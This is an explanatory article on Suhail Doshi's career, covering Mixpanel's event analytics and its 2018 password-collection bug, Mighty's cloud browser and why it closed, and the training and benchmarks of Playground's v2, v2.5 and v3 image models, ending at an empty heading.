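# Suhail Doshi's career: Mixpanel, Mighty and Playground AI

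## Mixpanel, 2009 to 2018

Suhail Doshi is a programmer who has started three software companies. He co-founded Mixpanel in 2009 and ran it until 2018. It sells event analytics, which is software that records each action a user takes in an app or on a website, so that its makers can see what people do there and whether they return. In 2019 he founded Mighty, which ran web browsers in data centers. In 2022 he moved on to Playground, which trained its own image-generation models, AI models that make a picture from a written description (a prompt). A new team took over Playground in late 2025. Mixpanel and Mighty both went through Y Combinator, a startup accelerator that gives batches of young companies money and advice and presents them to investors at a Demo Day. Its investments are small for venture capital. It funded two batches a year of about 200 startups, with $150,000 for each startup,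 according to its *How to Measure Your Product* (2018), and a tenth of that amount when Doshi first joined.

### From Slide to Y Combinator

In the spring of 2008, Doshi was studying computer systems engineering at Arizona State University when someone on a programmers' chat network invited him to intern at Slide, a maker of social network apps founded by PayPal co-founder Max Levchin. Doshi spent three months there without a fixed project, often working past midnight. He was struck by how much Slide's staff measured and how much the company spent on it. *How a PayPal 'Mafia' member helped this 26-year-old build an $865 million*, a Business Insider profile from March 2015, says Slide spent over $1 million on its own analytics software, a figure that seems to rest on Doshi's recollection seven years later. Holland (2011), in *How Two College Students Found a Niche in Custom Web Analytics*,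 reported that Slide, Facebook and the game maker Zynga all had to build such tools in-house because nothing on sale met their needs. Doshi's idea was to build one tool that any company could buy.

When Doshi sent Levchin a first prototype, Levchin did not think it would sell. He answered that "the Slides of the world would build this themselves." The objection was serious because the companies that most wanted such measurements also had engineers to spare. In 2015 Doshi still named in-house software, ahead of Google, as Mixpanel's real competitor.

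Back at university, Doshi looked for a partner by pitching a startup to several computer science students after a discrete mathematics class. According to Agardh, in *Mixpanel*, only Tim Trefren followed up. The two applied to Y Combinator in spring 2009, won a place in the Summer 2009 batch with $15,000, and spent the summer turning the prototype into a business. In later accounts, they dropped out of university. Holland, writing closer to the time, calls it an official leave of absence, which fits Doshi's explanation that they could always go back to school or find jobs if the company failed.

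In Mixpanel's *This pitch deck got our startup a $865M valuation in 2014*, Doshi recalls that he and Trefren pitched to ten investors in 2009, just after the recession hit, and that all ten turned them down. About ten months after Levchin's discouraging reply, his company Slide, where Doshi had got the idea for Mixpanel as an intern, became its first large customer. In 2010 Levchin and Michael Birch, a co-founder of the social network Bebo, led a seed round of roughly $500,000. Doshi told Business Insider that without that money "there would be no Mixpanel." The next year the founders struggled to raise a Series A, usually a startup's first large round of venture capital, and Levchin brokered a stopgap of $1.25 million with the venture firm Sequoia Capital.

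### How the product worked

To use Mixpanel, a developer pasted a short piece of code into an app at each point where a user might do something of interest, such as playing a song or adding an item to a shopping cart. Whenever a user did so, the code sent Mixpanel's servers a record of the event, along with "properties" that described it. Xconomy's *Data, Analytics, & Finding Your OKM* gave the example in July 2012 of how long a video played. Mixpanel could also tie events to a particular user, put that person's actions in order and check whether they had completed every step of a procedure, and a count of how many people reach each step is called a funnel.

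To see how this differs from counting page views, suppose a website has 1,000 visitors in January, of whom 200 sign up and 50 are still active a month later. In February, its owner buys advertising that doubles the traffic.

| | January | February |
|---|---|---|
| Page views | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Visitors | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Sign-ups | 200 | 200 |
| Still active after a month | 50 | 50 |

The funnel shows that the share of visitors who sign up fell from 20% to 10% in February, and that the site gained no more lasting users than in January, even though page views rose sharply. The January column also shows that four in five visitors leave without signing up, and that three in four of those who do sign up are gone within a month. Properties such as device type narrow the search further. If 10 of the 100 people who signed up on phones stayed, compared with 40 of the 100 on desktop computers,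 the phone version is the place to look first.

Doshi turned this into a public campaign. He called page views a "BS" metric and urged every company to choose One Key Metric, a number it would bet the business on. He thought Path, a mobile social network and Mixpanel customer, should count the moments users shared with friends, since someone can download an app and never open it again. For a publisher, he suggested counting readers who stayed at least a minute and shared at least one article. Business Insider pointed out that advertisers demanded page views and visitor numbers before they would spend anything, so a publisher that took Doshi's advice would have gone out of business. He replied that page views were already dying on phones, where people rarely click through to more pages.

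A funnel also shows where a problem is, but not how to fix it. Doshi acknowledged this in Smooke's *Inside the Mind of Mixpanel's CEO*, an interview that Mixpanel paid for. He said that making a button bigger will get it more clicks, but the clicks cannot show whether a better design would have made the button unnecessary.

Speed was the other selling point. Doshi said in 2012 that users of Omniture, an older rival that Adobe had bought, waited between 3 and 24 hours for new data, whereas Mixpanel aimed for three seconds. He thought people who had to wait a day for each answer asked fewer questions. Mixpanel's engineers had started with two existing databases, MySQL and Cassandra, but found them too hard to modify and in mid-2011 switched to their own, Arb (short for "arbitrary"). Customers paid by the data point. At the prices Xconomy reported, a startup sending 500,000 data points a month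 paid $150, or 30 cents per thousand, and a large company sending 20 million paid $2,000, or 10 cents per thousand.

### Growth and the 2014 round

In May 2012 the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led a Series A of $10.25 million. Levine (2012), the partner who joined Mixpanel's board, wrote in *Data Analytics for the Mobile Web* that the company was collecting 4 billion actions a month, had found its customers entirely by word of mouth, and would reach 7 billion actions a month by the end of May. Mixpanel (2012) made the same forecast in its press release. In July Doshi put the monthly total at more than 6 billion, so the forecast may have been slightly too high. Mixpanel then had 12 employees. An action is a single recorded event, so one customer with a hit game can add more to these totals than a hundred small startups.

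They still kept climbing, reaching 34 billion a month by December 2014, according to Daily Research News' *Mixpanel Secures $65m Growth Fund* (2014). That month Andreessen Horowitz alone invested another $65 million, at a valuation of $865 million including the new money. By Doshi's account, Mixpanel had been profitable since February 2012, so it did not need the money to survive. He told VentureBeat that he wanted to buy machine-learning companies, start a research team and move into data science for sales and finance. He also told VentureBeat that he accepted a smaller stake because "I think I can multiply the value of my company."

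Mixpanel had 3,000 paying customers in March 2015 and 3,500 that November. Doshi gave a later figure of almost 20,000 customers in the paid interview, but that almost certainly includes companies on free plans. Agardh counts only 6,000 paying customers as late as November 2022.

### Early machine learning

In November 2015 Mixpanel, which had billions of events in store, launched Predict, a free feature that estimated which of an app's users would take a chosen action. Doshi gave VentureBeat examples such as predicting who would eventually subscribe to a dating app and how many people would save five recipes on a cooking site. Predict took up to half an hour to produce predictions for millions of users.

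Eight years later he described the effort without much enthusiasm. In Latent Space's *The AI-First Graphics Editor*, a podcast interview from December 2023, he recalled a machine-learning team of four or five people, in about 2015 or 2016, that built two or three features. One predicted whether a user would churn, meaning stop using the product. Another predicted whether a user would convert, for instance by starting to pay. A third looked for anomalies, such as a sudden spike in traffic from one region. Most of it came down to logistic regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the probability *p* of an outcome as

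*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ))

Here each *x* is a fact about the user, such as the number of visits last week, and each *b* is a weight fitted to the records of past users. Doshi said the results "never quite seemed very groundbreaking," and he never expanded the team. He took online courses in machine learning at the time and returned to them in 2022.

Doshi was disappointed by how ordinary the technique was. Mixpanel's *Machine learning and product analytics*, an undated article that explains why the company later withdrew some of these features, identifies a different problem. Customers usually want to know what to change, and a prediction does not provide that. The best predictor of how often someone will use an app next month is likely to be how often they used it this month, which is accurate but does not help anyone trying to raise the number. Behavior that correlates with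 staying also may not cause it. If this diagnosis is right, a far more sophisticated model would have had the same problem. The article recommends experiments in which some users get a change and others do not.

### Layoffs and the password leak

The 2014 money paid for a rapid expansion that Doshi partly reversed a year later. In January 2016 Mixpanel laid off 18 of its more than 230 employees, most of them in sales. "We just overhired," Doshi told VentureBeat (2016), adding that the company would still meet its revenue target for the year. The cut of under 8% was modest compared with the growth planned in 2014, when an internal plan made tripling the sales staff the top priority and called for doubling the whole workforce every six to nine months. But rivals such as Amplitude and Heap were gaining ground, and in January 2017 Doshi shifted the company's focus to large corporate customers.

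The more serious failure involved Autotrack, which Mixpanel launched in August 2016. It recorded clicks and form entries across a website without requiring a developer to mark each event beforehand, so customers could later analyze the use of a button or field that nobody had thought to track. Because forms can contain passwords, Autotrack had filters to exclude them.

Autotrack's filters failed after the developers of React, a widely used library for building web pages, made a change in March 2017. The change copied the contents of password fields into the fields' attributes, which Autotrack read but did not filter. Nobody at Mixpanel noticed until a customer reported the problem on January 5, 2018. "We didn't catch it, it's that simple," Doshi said, according to MSSP Alert. According to Mixpanel's *Update on Autotrack data collection*, engineers put a filter on the company's servers on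 January 9 and had deleted all the collected data by February 1. About 4% of customers' projects had sent such data, and the company found no sign that anyone had looked at it. The Register's *Web analytics outfit Mixpanel slurped surfers' passwords* (2018) reported that the public learned of the leak when a Reddit user posted the notice Mixpanel had sent to customers.

Mixpanel called the leak a bug. Englehardt, Acar and Narayanan disagreed in *No boundaries for credentials*, because the repaired version still collected passwords on some sites. Many login pages have a "show password" button, which turns the password field into an ordinary text field. Autotrack then relied on checking whether the field's name contained "pass". In a sample of 36,972 password fields from across the web, 15% had names that this check would miss, such as "pwd". Mixpanel said customers should mark sensitive fields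 by hand, but the reason to use Autotrack was to avoid going through fields by hand. The researchers concluded that the whole approach was unsafe, though they credited Mixpanel with handling the original incident quickly and openly. The company switched Autotrack off for new projects and put the product on hold.

### The handover

In April 2018 Doshi told his employees that he was stepping down as chief executive in favor of Amir Movafaghi, the chief operating officer. Movafaghi had joined the year before, after a long spell at Twitter and a post as finance chief of the software company Spiceworks. Doshi, who had run Mixpanel since he was 20, told CNBC at the time that he was leaving the role because he was exhausted. According to Movafaghi's recollection in Business Insider's *This former Twitter exec took over as CEO of an $865 million*, Doshi told the staff that his successor "gets me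 more excited about Mixpanel." Doshi took some time off and stayed on as chairman of the board.

When Doshi handed over the business, it had about 300 employees, and Movafaghi expected close to $100 million in revenue that year. But Agardh says that in 2018 the company had "lost focus" and was losing customers. Its Net Promoter Score, the percentage of customers who would warmly recommend a product minus the percentage who would warn others off it, was 15. Mixpanel has remained private since. It raised $200 million in November 2021 at a valuation of about $1 billion, not far above its 2014 valuation. Jen Taylor succeeded Movafaghi as chief executive in September 2025.

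## Mighty and the turn to AI, 2019 to 2022

### From Windows to the browser

In the spring of 2019, about a year after he handed over Mixpanel, Doshi began work on Mighty. He first planned to stream all of Microsoft Windows from a data center. But the people he talked to spent most of their time in a web browser and mainly wanted a faster one, according to 9to5Google's *Mighty wants to ‘make Chrome faster’ by streaming a browser* (2021). So he built a cloud browser, which runs in a data center and streams to the user's screen as video. His team made it by modifying Chromium, the open-source code underneath Google Chrome.

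Doshi took Mighty through Y Combinator, his second time there. A host of Latent Space remembered seeing Mighty at one of the last Demo Days that investors attended in person. Y Combinator moved the event online in March 2020, so Mighty was most likely in the Summer 2019 batch.

Doshi told Latent Space that the real objective of the browser was "to try to make a new kind of computer." He wondered why anyone should have to think about upgrading a computer. Most of the applications people used had already moved into the browser, which was in effect becoming their operating system. If the browser ran in a data center, its owner could add memory and processors there, and web apps could use far more computing power than a laptop has.

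Mighty launched publicly on April 27, 2021, for Macs only, at $30 a month. Each user's browser had 16 virtual processors on a server with two Intel Xeon chips running at up to 4 GHz, plus Nvidia graphics chips and 16 GB of memory. The program on the Mac needed at most 500 MB of memory, which Mighty said was a tenth of what Chrome used. Paul Graham, the co-founder of Y Combinator, which had backed Mighty, thought there was "a good chance it's the new default infrastructure."

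Suhail Doshi said on Product Hunt, a site where people discuss new products, that Mighty was live only in California and New York and had a waiting list. Mighty designed its own servers to keep costs down and had to place them close to users. Because of the chip shortage, new servers took more than ten weeks to arrive. Doshi did not want to buy hardware ahead of demand, which he said was how most hardware companies burned out.

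### From keystroke to screen

When someone using Mighty types a letter into an online document, the program on the Mac encrypts the keystroke and sends it to the server. There, Chromium passes it to the document's code, written in JavaScript, then works out the new layout and draws the page. An encoder compresses the picture into a frame of H.265 video. The server sends the frame back over the internet, and the Mac decodes it and shows it in a window.

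The first difficulty is the amount of data. A 4K picture has 3,840 × 2,160 pixels, or about 8.3 million. At 24 bits a pixel and 60 frames a second, uncompressed video would need about 12 gigabits a second. Mighty's baseline was a 100-megabit connection, so the encoder had to shrink the picture at least 120-fold. Cloudflare, which runs a large network of data centers, had a rival remote browser that needed less data. It sent the commands for drawing a page, and the user's computer drew it.

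Time is the second. At 30 frames a second there is a new frame every 33 milliseconds, and at 60 frames a second every 17. The server has to draw and encode frames at that pace or the picture stutters. Network delay does not lower the frame rate, because one frame can be on its way while the server draws the next, but it does lengthen the wait between pressing a key and seeing the letter. With some plausible numbers, the wait adds up like this:

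| Step | Mighty | Local browser |
|---|---|---|
| Keystroke travels to the server | 10 ms | none |
| Run the JavaScript and draw the page | 17 ms | 17 ms |
| Encode the frame | 5 ms | none |
| Frame travels back | 10 ms | none |
| Decode the frame | 5 ms | none |
| Wait for the screen to refresh | 8 ms | 8 ms |
| Total | 55 ms | 25 ms |

Streaming therefore adds a fixed delay *d* to every action, here 30 milliseconds, and has to earn it back through faster computing. If a task takes time *T* on the laptop and the server is *s* times as fast, Mighty wins only when

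*T* × (1 − 1/*s*) > *d*

If the server is twice as fast as the laptop, only tasks that take the laptop more than 60 milliseconds finish sooner. A design file that takes four seconds to open would open in about two, but typing would feel slightly slower.

In his launch post, quoted in Slashdot's *Mighty's Plan To Reignite the Future of Desktop Computing* (2021), Doshi argued that lag would have been a real problem five years earlier. Since then, faster Wi-Fi, 100-megabit connections, cheaper graphics chips and quick H.265 encoders had become common. Mighty had also written its own network protocol and connected Chromium directly to the encoder. Doshi promised 60 frames a second in the post, but in 2023 he said Mighty had streamed at 30.

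### Objections at launch

Many readers of Slashdot, a news site popular with programmers, were hostile to Mighty, mainly over privacy, since every password and bank balance would pass through another company's machine. Mighty replied that it encrypted keystrokes sent to its servers, would never sell cookies or browsing history, and would have an outside firm audit its code and infrastructure every year. This encryption protected against eavesdroppers, but the server had to decrypt the keystrokes to run the page, so users still had to trust Mighty. Doshi's previous company, Mixpanel, had accidentally collected passwords three years before. One Product Hunt commenter asked for a version he could run on his own server, which would have removed most of the problem.

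The price also drew complaints. Mighty cost $30 a month, or $360 a year, while other browsers were free. One Slashdot reader ran 50 Chrome tabs without trouble on a ten-year-old PC that had cost $150, and pointed out that extra memory only has to be bought once. Others noted that companies such as Citrix had been streaming whole desktops to cheap office machines for over a decade.

But some users did have the problem that Mighty set out to solve. Derek Nuzum, who had used it for about a month, wrote on Product Hunt that his 2020 Intel MacBook Pro had been "a jet engine for 8 hours a day" when running web apps such as Zendesk and Miro, but was silent with Mighty. A Mighty employee was still using a 2014 MacBook Pro that he said he would otherwise have replaced.

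The blog post *Mighty* (2021) quotes a comment by the programmer Francisco Tolmasky, who wondered why ordinary apps ran well on a $600 iPad while web apps struggled on expensive computers. If the problem was how people built web apps, a faster machine would reduce the slowness without fixing its cause. In a second article, 9to5Google accepted the idea but thought it made more sense as a Chrome feature, because Google already had the data centers.

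### Why Doshi stopped

On November 13, 2022, Doshi (2022) announced on Twitter that he had decided the week before to stop working on Mighty after three and a half years. He wrote that "much of the web is bound by single core performance" of JavaScript, and that chips were improving too slowly for Mighty to benefit users enough. He thought Mighty could deliver a "2x" improvement, but not the five or ten times it needed, which he considered an "Ok business, not mass market changing."

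JavaScript in a web page runs mostly on one thread, called the main thread, which carries out one sequence of instructions at a time, so extra processor cores do not speed it up. Eyes Above The Waves (2024), a blog about building browser engines, calls the main thread "very often the bottleneck" for an application. *High Performance Networking in Google Chrome* explains that Chrome gives tabs separate processes, which can run on separate cores, but that drawing and JavaScript within a page take turns on a single thread. Sixteen processors therefore help someone with many busy tabs much more than someone waiting for one slow page.

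Amdahl's law, a standard formula for the gain from parallel computing, gives the size of the effect. If a share *p* of the work can be spread over *n* cores, the speed-up is

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*)

If 90% of a web app's work is single-threaded, *p* is 0.1, and sixteen cores make the app only 1.10 times as fast. An unlimited number would make it 1.11 times as fast. Any further speedup has to come from faster cores. If each of the sixteen cores is also twice as fast, the app runs about 2.2 times as fast, close to Doshi's "2x". Reaching 5x would require cores about 4.5 times as fast as the laptop's, which no chip on the market had.

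Meanwhile, laptops were catching up. In November 2020, five months before Mighty's launch, Apple released its M1 chip, whose individual cores were among the fastest in any computer. Apple did not sell the chip to other manufacturers, so Mighty's servers depended on Intel and AMD. A commenter on Product Hunt raised the M1 on launch day. Doshi then hoped to get around the hardware limit in software, and wrote there that Mighty might reuse compiled JavaScript and make Chrome "handle CPU parallelism better for a single tab." By 2023 he thought changing JavaScript was most likely "a fool's errand."

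His argument is sound on speed but weaker on memory. When a laptop runs out of memory, it moves data to and from its disk, and everything slows down however fast the cores are. Mighty avoided this. In the same launch-day discussion, an M1 owner said Chrome "still crawls because of ram." But extra memory is hard to sell as a subscription. *Sunsetting Mighty* (2022), a blog post on the closure, asks whether the owner of an Intel Mac would rather pay $30 a month or save up for a new Mac. An M1 MacBook Air cost $999 at launch, about the price of 33 months of Mighty.

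The product also had faults unrelated to the chip industry. Chase Lambert, a Mighty engineer quoted in the same post, wrote that many users stopped paying. Among the top reasons were network stutters, instability and missing features such as webcam support. In some cases a heavily loaded Mighty was slower than Chrome, and the team never fully worked out why. Doshi's account therefore seems slightly oversimplified. Slow progress in chips explains why Mighty could not become ten times faster, but customers who left because it lacked webcam support might have stayed with a more finished product that was only twice as fast.

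Doshi told Latent Space that Mighty could have become "some kind of enterprise business" and perhaps made a lot of money, but that it would not have been the new kind of computer he wanted. Browsertech Digest's *Mighty & The Neobrowsers* (2022), published the day after the announcement, judged that Mighty had proved the technology but had not found a large enough market. Mighty's closest rival, Whist, sold to companies by emphasizing security and streamed only the tabs a user chose, so it did not need to keep an expensive graphics chip ready for everyone. Mighty could have done the same. Doshi still had about half the money he had raised, "enough to do another Mighty," and preferred to spend it on something with more potential.

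Local browsers have since kept getting faster, though slowly. Google's *A Double Victory for Web Speed* reports that Chrome gained 5% in about a year on Speedometer, a test of how quickly web apps respond, and set a record score on a MacBook Pro with Apple's M5 chip.

### From the address bar to images

Doshi came to AI through a small browser feature, the address bar. In the spring of 2022, his team was working on a Windows version of Mighty that was taking a long time, and he had little to do. In early 2023, he said on The Cognitive Revolution's episode *The Pixel Revolution with Playground AI's Suhail Doshi* that he had looked at Chromium's address bar and found it "quite dumb." It relied largely on if-then rules and put frequently visited links at the bottom of the list. He suspected that Google's product managers were afraid to change it because any drop in searches could cost billions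 of dollars.

Doshi set out to predict where a user wanted to go from the first few letters they typed, using data from staff and from users who opted in. A cloud browser could use such predictions to load a page before the user pressed Enter, which Lambert lists among the possible uses of Mighty's spare hardware. If the guess was correct, the page would appear at once, however slow its JavaScript was. Doshi went back to the online machine-learning courses from fast.ai that he had first taken at Mixpanel, and talked to OpenAI about whether its language model GPT-3 could make the predictions quickly enough. His team also tried using GPT-3 to summarize blog posts in three bullet points, and found that it sometimes made things up. Doshi also tried to intern at AI companies, according to Recall's *The Hunt for State of the Art* (2024), an automated summary of a later interview.

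By then image generation had taken off. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and Doshi remembers it as the first big viral moment for generative AI. (The Latent Space interview credits this to the "avocado chair", but that picture came from the first DALL-E, in January 2021.) In August, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion along with its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone could run or build on it. Doshi had got the weights a week or two early through Emad Mostaque, the company's founder.

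One night at about 11, Doshi opened his notes app and listed every kind of AI company he could think of, with the firms already in each. Replicate ran other people's models for a fee. Mosaic helped customers train their own. Weights & Biases, which records and charts what happens during training, was more or less Mixpanel for AI. Doshi thought he might be very good at competing with it, but that it would bore him. Near the end of the list he wrote "prompt" with a question mark, because he could hardly think of anyone making tools for writing and managing prompts.

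Doshi got the idea from watching OpenAI's Playground, a web page where developers could try out GPT-3. It started as little more than a text box and gradually gained sliders, a choice of models and a way to insert text in the middle of a passage. Doshi concluded that the demo was becoming a product without anyone having planned it, and he expected the same to happen with images. Most people then used Stable Diffusion through code, which he compared to working from a command line, and he did not think they would put up with it for long.

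Doshi chose images over text partly because a visual medium had the most room for a rich set of controls and partly because so many companies were already working on language. The customers were mostly hobbyists, which was a risk for someone who had made his money selling to businesses. He expected businesses to follow once the tools were good enough, much as Mixpanel had started with small companies and moved up to large ones. He also makes music, and he could imagine working on a creative tool until three in the morning.

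OpenAI was the obvious threat, so Doshi asked Aditya Ramesh, a co-creator of DALL-E 2, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about their plans. He told them that if they planned to build a proper image editor, he would stop and do something else. After a couple of conversations, he understood that OpenAI would focus mainly on language, which was useful to know in 2022 but did not commit the company for later years.

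Doshi sees the move to AI as less abrupt than it looks. Mighty tried to move computing off the laptop, and it failed because web apps could not use many cores at once. An AI model consists mostly of multiplications that a graphics chip can do in parallel. By Amdahl's formula, the maximum speedup is 1.11 times when 10% of the work is parallel and 1,000 times when 99.9% is. Doshi told Latent Space that the new kind of computer might turn out to be the models themselves.

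Mighty also left him with a couple of million dollars' worth of machines, a team that knew how to run them, and suppliers who could get him new hardware early. In the thread announcing Mighty's closure, he put its intellectual property up for sale and ended with a link to Playground. He summed up the move as "Burned the boat. All in on AI," according to Product Hunt's *AI in your keyboard* (2023), which also reports that Playground's first version made pictures with either Stable Diffusion or DALL-E.

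## Playground's image models, 2023 to 2024

### Why Playground trained its own

In its first year, Playground offered other companies' models through its own interface. One of them was Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which Stability AI released with public weights in July 2023. Users liked it, but Doshi thought they could do too little with it. Hands came out wrong, eyes looked odd, and a picture might at best illustrate a blog post. He told Latent Space that graphics was still at its "GPT-2 moment," referring to the 2019 language model, which had few practical uses. He wanted people to be able to highlight a mouth in a photograph and ask for a smile, but no interface could offer that unless the underlying model could do it. He saw little progress in open models since SDXL, so Playground could either wait for a better one or train its own from scratch.

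### How a diffusion model makes a picture

SDXL and Playground's own models are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. In training, a program takes a picture with a caption and adds random noise:

*x* = *x*₀ + *σn*

Here *x*₀ is the clean picture, *n* is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and *σ* sets the strength of the noise. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and estimates the clean picture. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. The noise schedule determines which noise levels the network is trained on and which ones it steps through when generating an image.

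To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise. The network estimates a clean picture, the program moves part of the way toward it, and this repeats a few dozen times at progressively lower noise levels. Early steps determine the layout and overall brightness, and later ones fill in the detail.

Doing this on every pixel would be slow, so SDXL works on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent. A separate network, the variational autoencoder (VAE), turns 1,024 × 1,024 pixels with three color values each into a grid of 128 × 128 points with four numbers each, which is 1/48 as much data. The VAE then turns the finished latent back into pixels. Any detail it cannot reproduce, such as small lettering, is lost even if the main network is good.

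A text encoder, which is a language model, converts the prompt into lists of numbers that the main network uses at every step. According to NVIDIA's *Model Overview*, SDXL added a second text encoder, and its main network is three times as large as the one in earlier versions of Stable Diffusion.

### Playground v2

Playground released its v2 image model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, on December 5, 2023 (Playground, 2023). The team had trained it in stages on pictures 256, 512 and then 1,024 pixels wide, and released the weights from all three stages, though companies usually release only the last. Doshi hoped academics, who often have one to eight suitable chips, would start their own research from the 512-pixel version.

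V2 had the same architecture as SDXL, so any improvement had to come from the data and training. Doshi said much of the work was choosing pictures, filtering them and fixing captions, which "doesn't really feel like AI."

The license for v2 was more restrictive than Latent Space's description of the model as "fully open source" suggested. Companies could use v2 commercially for free unless images were their core business and they had more than a million monthly users, in which case they had to ask Playground for a license, which it could refuse. Nobody could use the model or its pictures to improve any other text-to-image model, an awkward rule for the academics Doshi hoped to help. Playground's *Clarify permission to fine tune*, a change to the license of the next version, v2.5, kept both limits but expressly allowed people to train that model further on their own pictures.

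To compare v2 with SDXL, Playground showed thousands of its users pairs of images made from over 2,600 prompts. It asked them to judge how good each image looked and how well it matched the prompt. Users chose v2 2.5 times as often as SDXL, or in about 71% of the comparisons that had a winner.

Playground also introduced MJHQ-30K, an automatic test that uses 30,000 pictures made with Midjourney, 3,000 in each of ten categories such as people, fashion and logos. Doshi chose Midjourney because he considered it the best image generator, and he thought researchers too often compared their work with something they knew they could beat.

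The test uses a standard measure called Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A model makes pictures from the same prompts, and an image-recognition network reduces every picture to a list of numbers. FID then compares the averages *μ* and the covariances *Σ* of the two sets:

FID = ‖*μ*₁ − *μ*₂‖² + Tr(*Σ*₁ + *Σ*₂ − 2(*Σ*₁*Σ*₂)^½)

A lower score means that the two sets are more alike. SDXL scored 9.55, v2 scored 7.07 and v2.5 later scored 4.48.

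FID here measures resemblance to Midjourney, so a model that made better pictures than Midjourney in a different style would score worse. It also compares whole sets of pictures, so shuffling a model's pictures among the prompts would leave the score unchanged, even though almost none would then match their prompts. The v2.5 team checked this score during training to see whether the model was improving, so it is weaker evidence about the finished model.

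### Playground v2.5

Doshi already knew that v2 drew misshapen or blurry eyes and had a limited range of color. Playground kept v2's architecture for v2.5 so that it could fix such problems quickly before starting on v3. It released v2.5 in February 2024, again with the weights. *Playground v2.5* (Li, Kamko and colleagues, 2024) describes three changes.

**Color and contrast.** SDXL could not make a pure black or pure white picture because of its noise schedule. Even at the highest noise level, about 7% of the original picture remains in Stable Diffusion's training examples. The network can always detect the picture's overall brightness from that remainder, because averaging over the whole picture cancels most of the noise. Over 128 × 128 points, the noise average is typically within about 0.008 of zero, while 7% of a brightness of 1 is 0.07. When the network makes a new picture, it starts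 from pure noise with an average near zero, so the result drifts toward medium brightness.

SDXL and v2 partly worked around this with offset noise, which randomly makes the whole noise pattern lighter or darker. For v2.5, the team trained a new model from scratch with EDM, a 2022 framework with a much higher maximum noise level. At EDM's usual settings, only about 0.6% of the picture remains, too little to stand out from the noise even after averaging. The team also shifted training toward heavier noise, because neighboring pixels in a large picture are so similar that the same amount of noise hides less.

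Image models are usually trained only on square pictures at first, and models trained that way tend to repeat or misplace the subject in wide and tall ones. SDXL's developers had tried to prevent this by sorting pictures into "buckets" of similar shape and giving the network the target size. But most of their pictures were square, so the model still trained less on other shapes. Playground kept the buckets and drew from them more evenly.

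People notice a malformed hand at once, even though it may cover only a small part of a picture and add little to the training error. To improve such human details, Playground finished training on a small set of excellent pictures, selected automatically from users' ratings. This followed a method Meta had used for its image model Emu. The team tried several such sets and compared the results on a fixed list of prompts.

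Li and colleagues tested only finished models, so their results do not show how much each change contributed.

Playground ran the user study inside its own product, using 1,000 prompts that its users had written. At least seven people judged each pair of pictures without knowing which model had made which. A model needed a lead of at least two votes to win a pair, so with seven voters, 5–2 was a win and 4–3 was a tie. Against SDXL, v2.5 won 4.8 times as often as it lost, or about 83% of the time if there were no ties.

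Counting by pairs magnifies a lead, so v2.5's share of individual votes was probably below 83%. If every voter independently had a 61% chance of choosing v2.5, it would win 4.8 times as many pairs as SDXL, with nearly half of all pairs tied. Some pairs were surely more lopsided than others, so the real share was probably above 61%. The 4.8 ratio is not strictly comparable with v2's ratio of 2.5, because this time Playground asked only which picture looked better.

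V2.5 also beat SDXL in every aspect ratio tested, from 9:16 to 16:9, and on 200 prompts for pictures of people. Blind voting by thousands of people is good evidence of what Playground's users liked. But the company ran the study with its own users' prompts and had tuned the model to its users' ratings, so other people with other prompts might have liked it less. V2.5 also beat Midjourney 5.2, but Midjourney had released version 6 two months earlier. By Doshi's own rule of comparing yourself with the best, Playground should have tested V2.5 against version 6.

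Playground v2.5 improved on SDXL almost entirely in how its pictures looked. On DPG-bench, which tests how closely pictures follow long prompts, v2.5 later scored 75.5 and SDXL 74.7.

### Playground v3

In September 2024, Liu, Akhgari and colleagues described v3 in *Playground v3*. They designed the model mainly to follow prompts. It has 24 billion weights, while Playground lists v2 at about 3 billion.

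Most earlier models used only the final output of a text encoder. V3 uses the output of every layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. Different layers hold different mixtures of information about single words and whole sentences, and Liu and colleagues argue that relying on one layer loses much of this information. They built the image network with the same 32-layer structure as Llama, so each image layer receives the output of the matching Llama layer and processes it together with the picture. The team left Llama's weights unchanged, and Llama runs only once per picture, however many noise-removal steps follow.

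Long prompts benefit most from a language model. SDXL's text encoders read at most 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the prompts in one of Playground's tests averaged about 256. To follow a prompt such as "a red cup to the left of a blue book," an image model has to match each color and position to the right object, which gets harder with each added object. The ordinary text used to train a language model contains far more sentences like this than the short captions used to train an encoder.

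Better captions probably helped too. Playground built its own captioning model and wrote six captions for each training picture, ranging from a few words to a detailed description, then chose one at random each time the picture was used in training. Liu and colleagues credit both the captions and the link to Llama, but do not measure their effects separately.

The team also trained a new VAE with 16 numbers at each point instead of four, which helps with small faces and lettering. At 1,024 pixels, its squared error in rebuilding a picture was about 70% lower than SDXL's. Late in training, the model sometimes stopped producing meaningful pictures. The usual remedies failed, so the team counted unusually large weight changes at each step and skipped the step if there were too many.

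On GenEval, which uses object detection to check whether pictures match short prompts, v3 scored 0.76 and Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.74:

| | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3 | Playground v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Two objects | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Counting | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Colors | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Position | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Right color on right object | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
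| Overall | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

V3's lead comes from its position score. Without that score, Stable Diffusion 3 would be ahead by 0.83 to 0.80. V3 did better on long prompts, scoring 87.0 on DPG-bench against 84.1 for the medium-sized version of Stable Diffusion 3. On a harder version of the benchmark that Playground built, V3 scored 88.6%, compared with 80.1% for Ideogram 2 and 78.7% for Flux-pro, two strong commercial rivals. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote that test's prompts by describing pictures that Playground's users had rated, and it also marked the results.

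Liu and colleagues also claim that v3 has "super-human" graphic design ability. They collected about 4,000 human-made designs, such as logos, posters and stickers, described each with their captioning model, and had v3 make a new version from the description. Users preferred v3's versions in every category. But each description already contained the designer's idea, wording and layout. The study shows that v3 could produce an attractive version of a finished design, which is much easier than working from a client's brief.

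With the v3 paper, Playground released only CapsBench, a test of 200 images and 2,471 questions for captioning models. It did not release v3's weights, so outside researchers could not run the model themselves as they could v2 and v2.5.

### Who did the research

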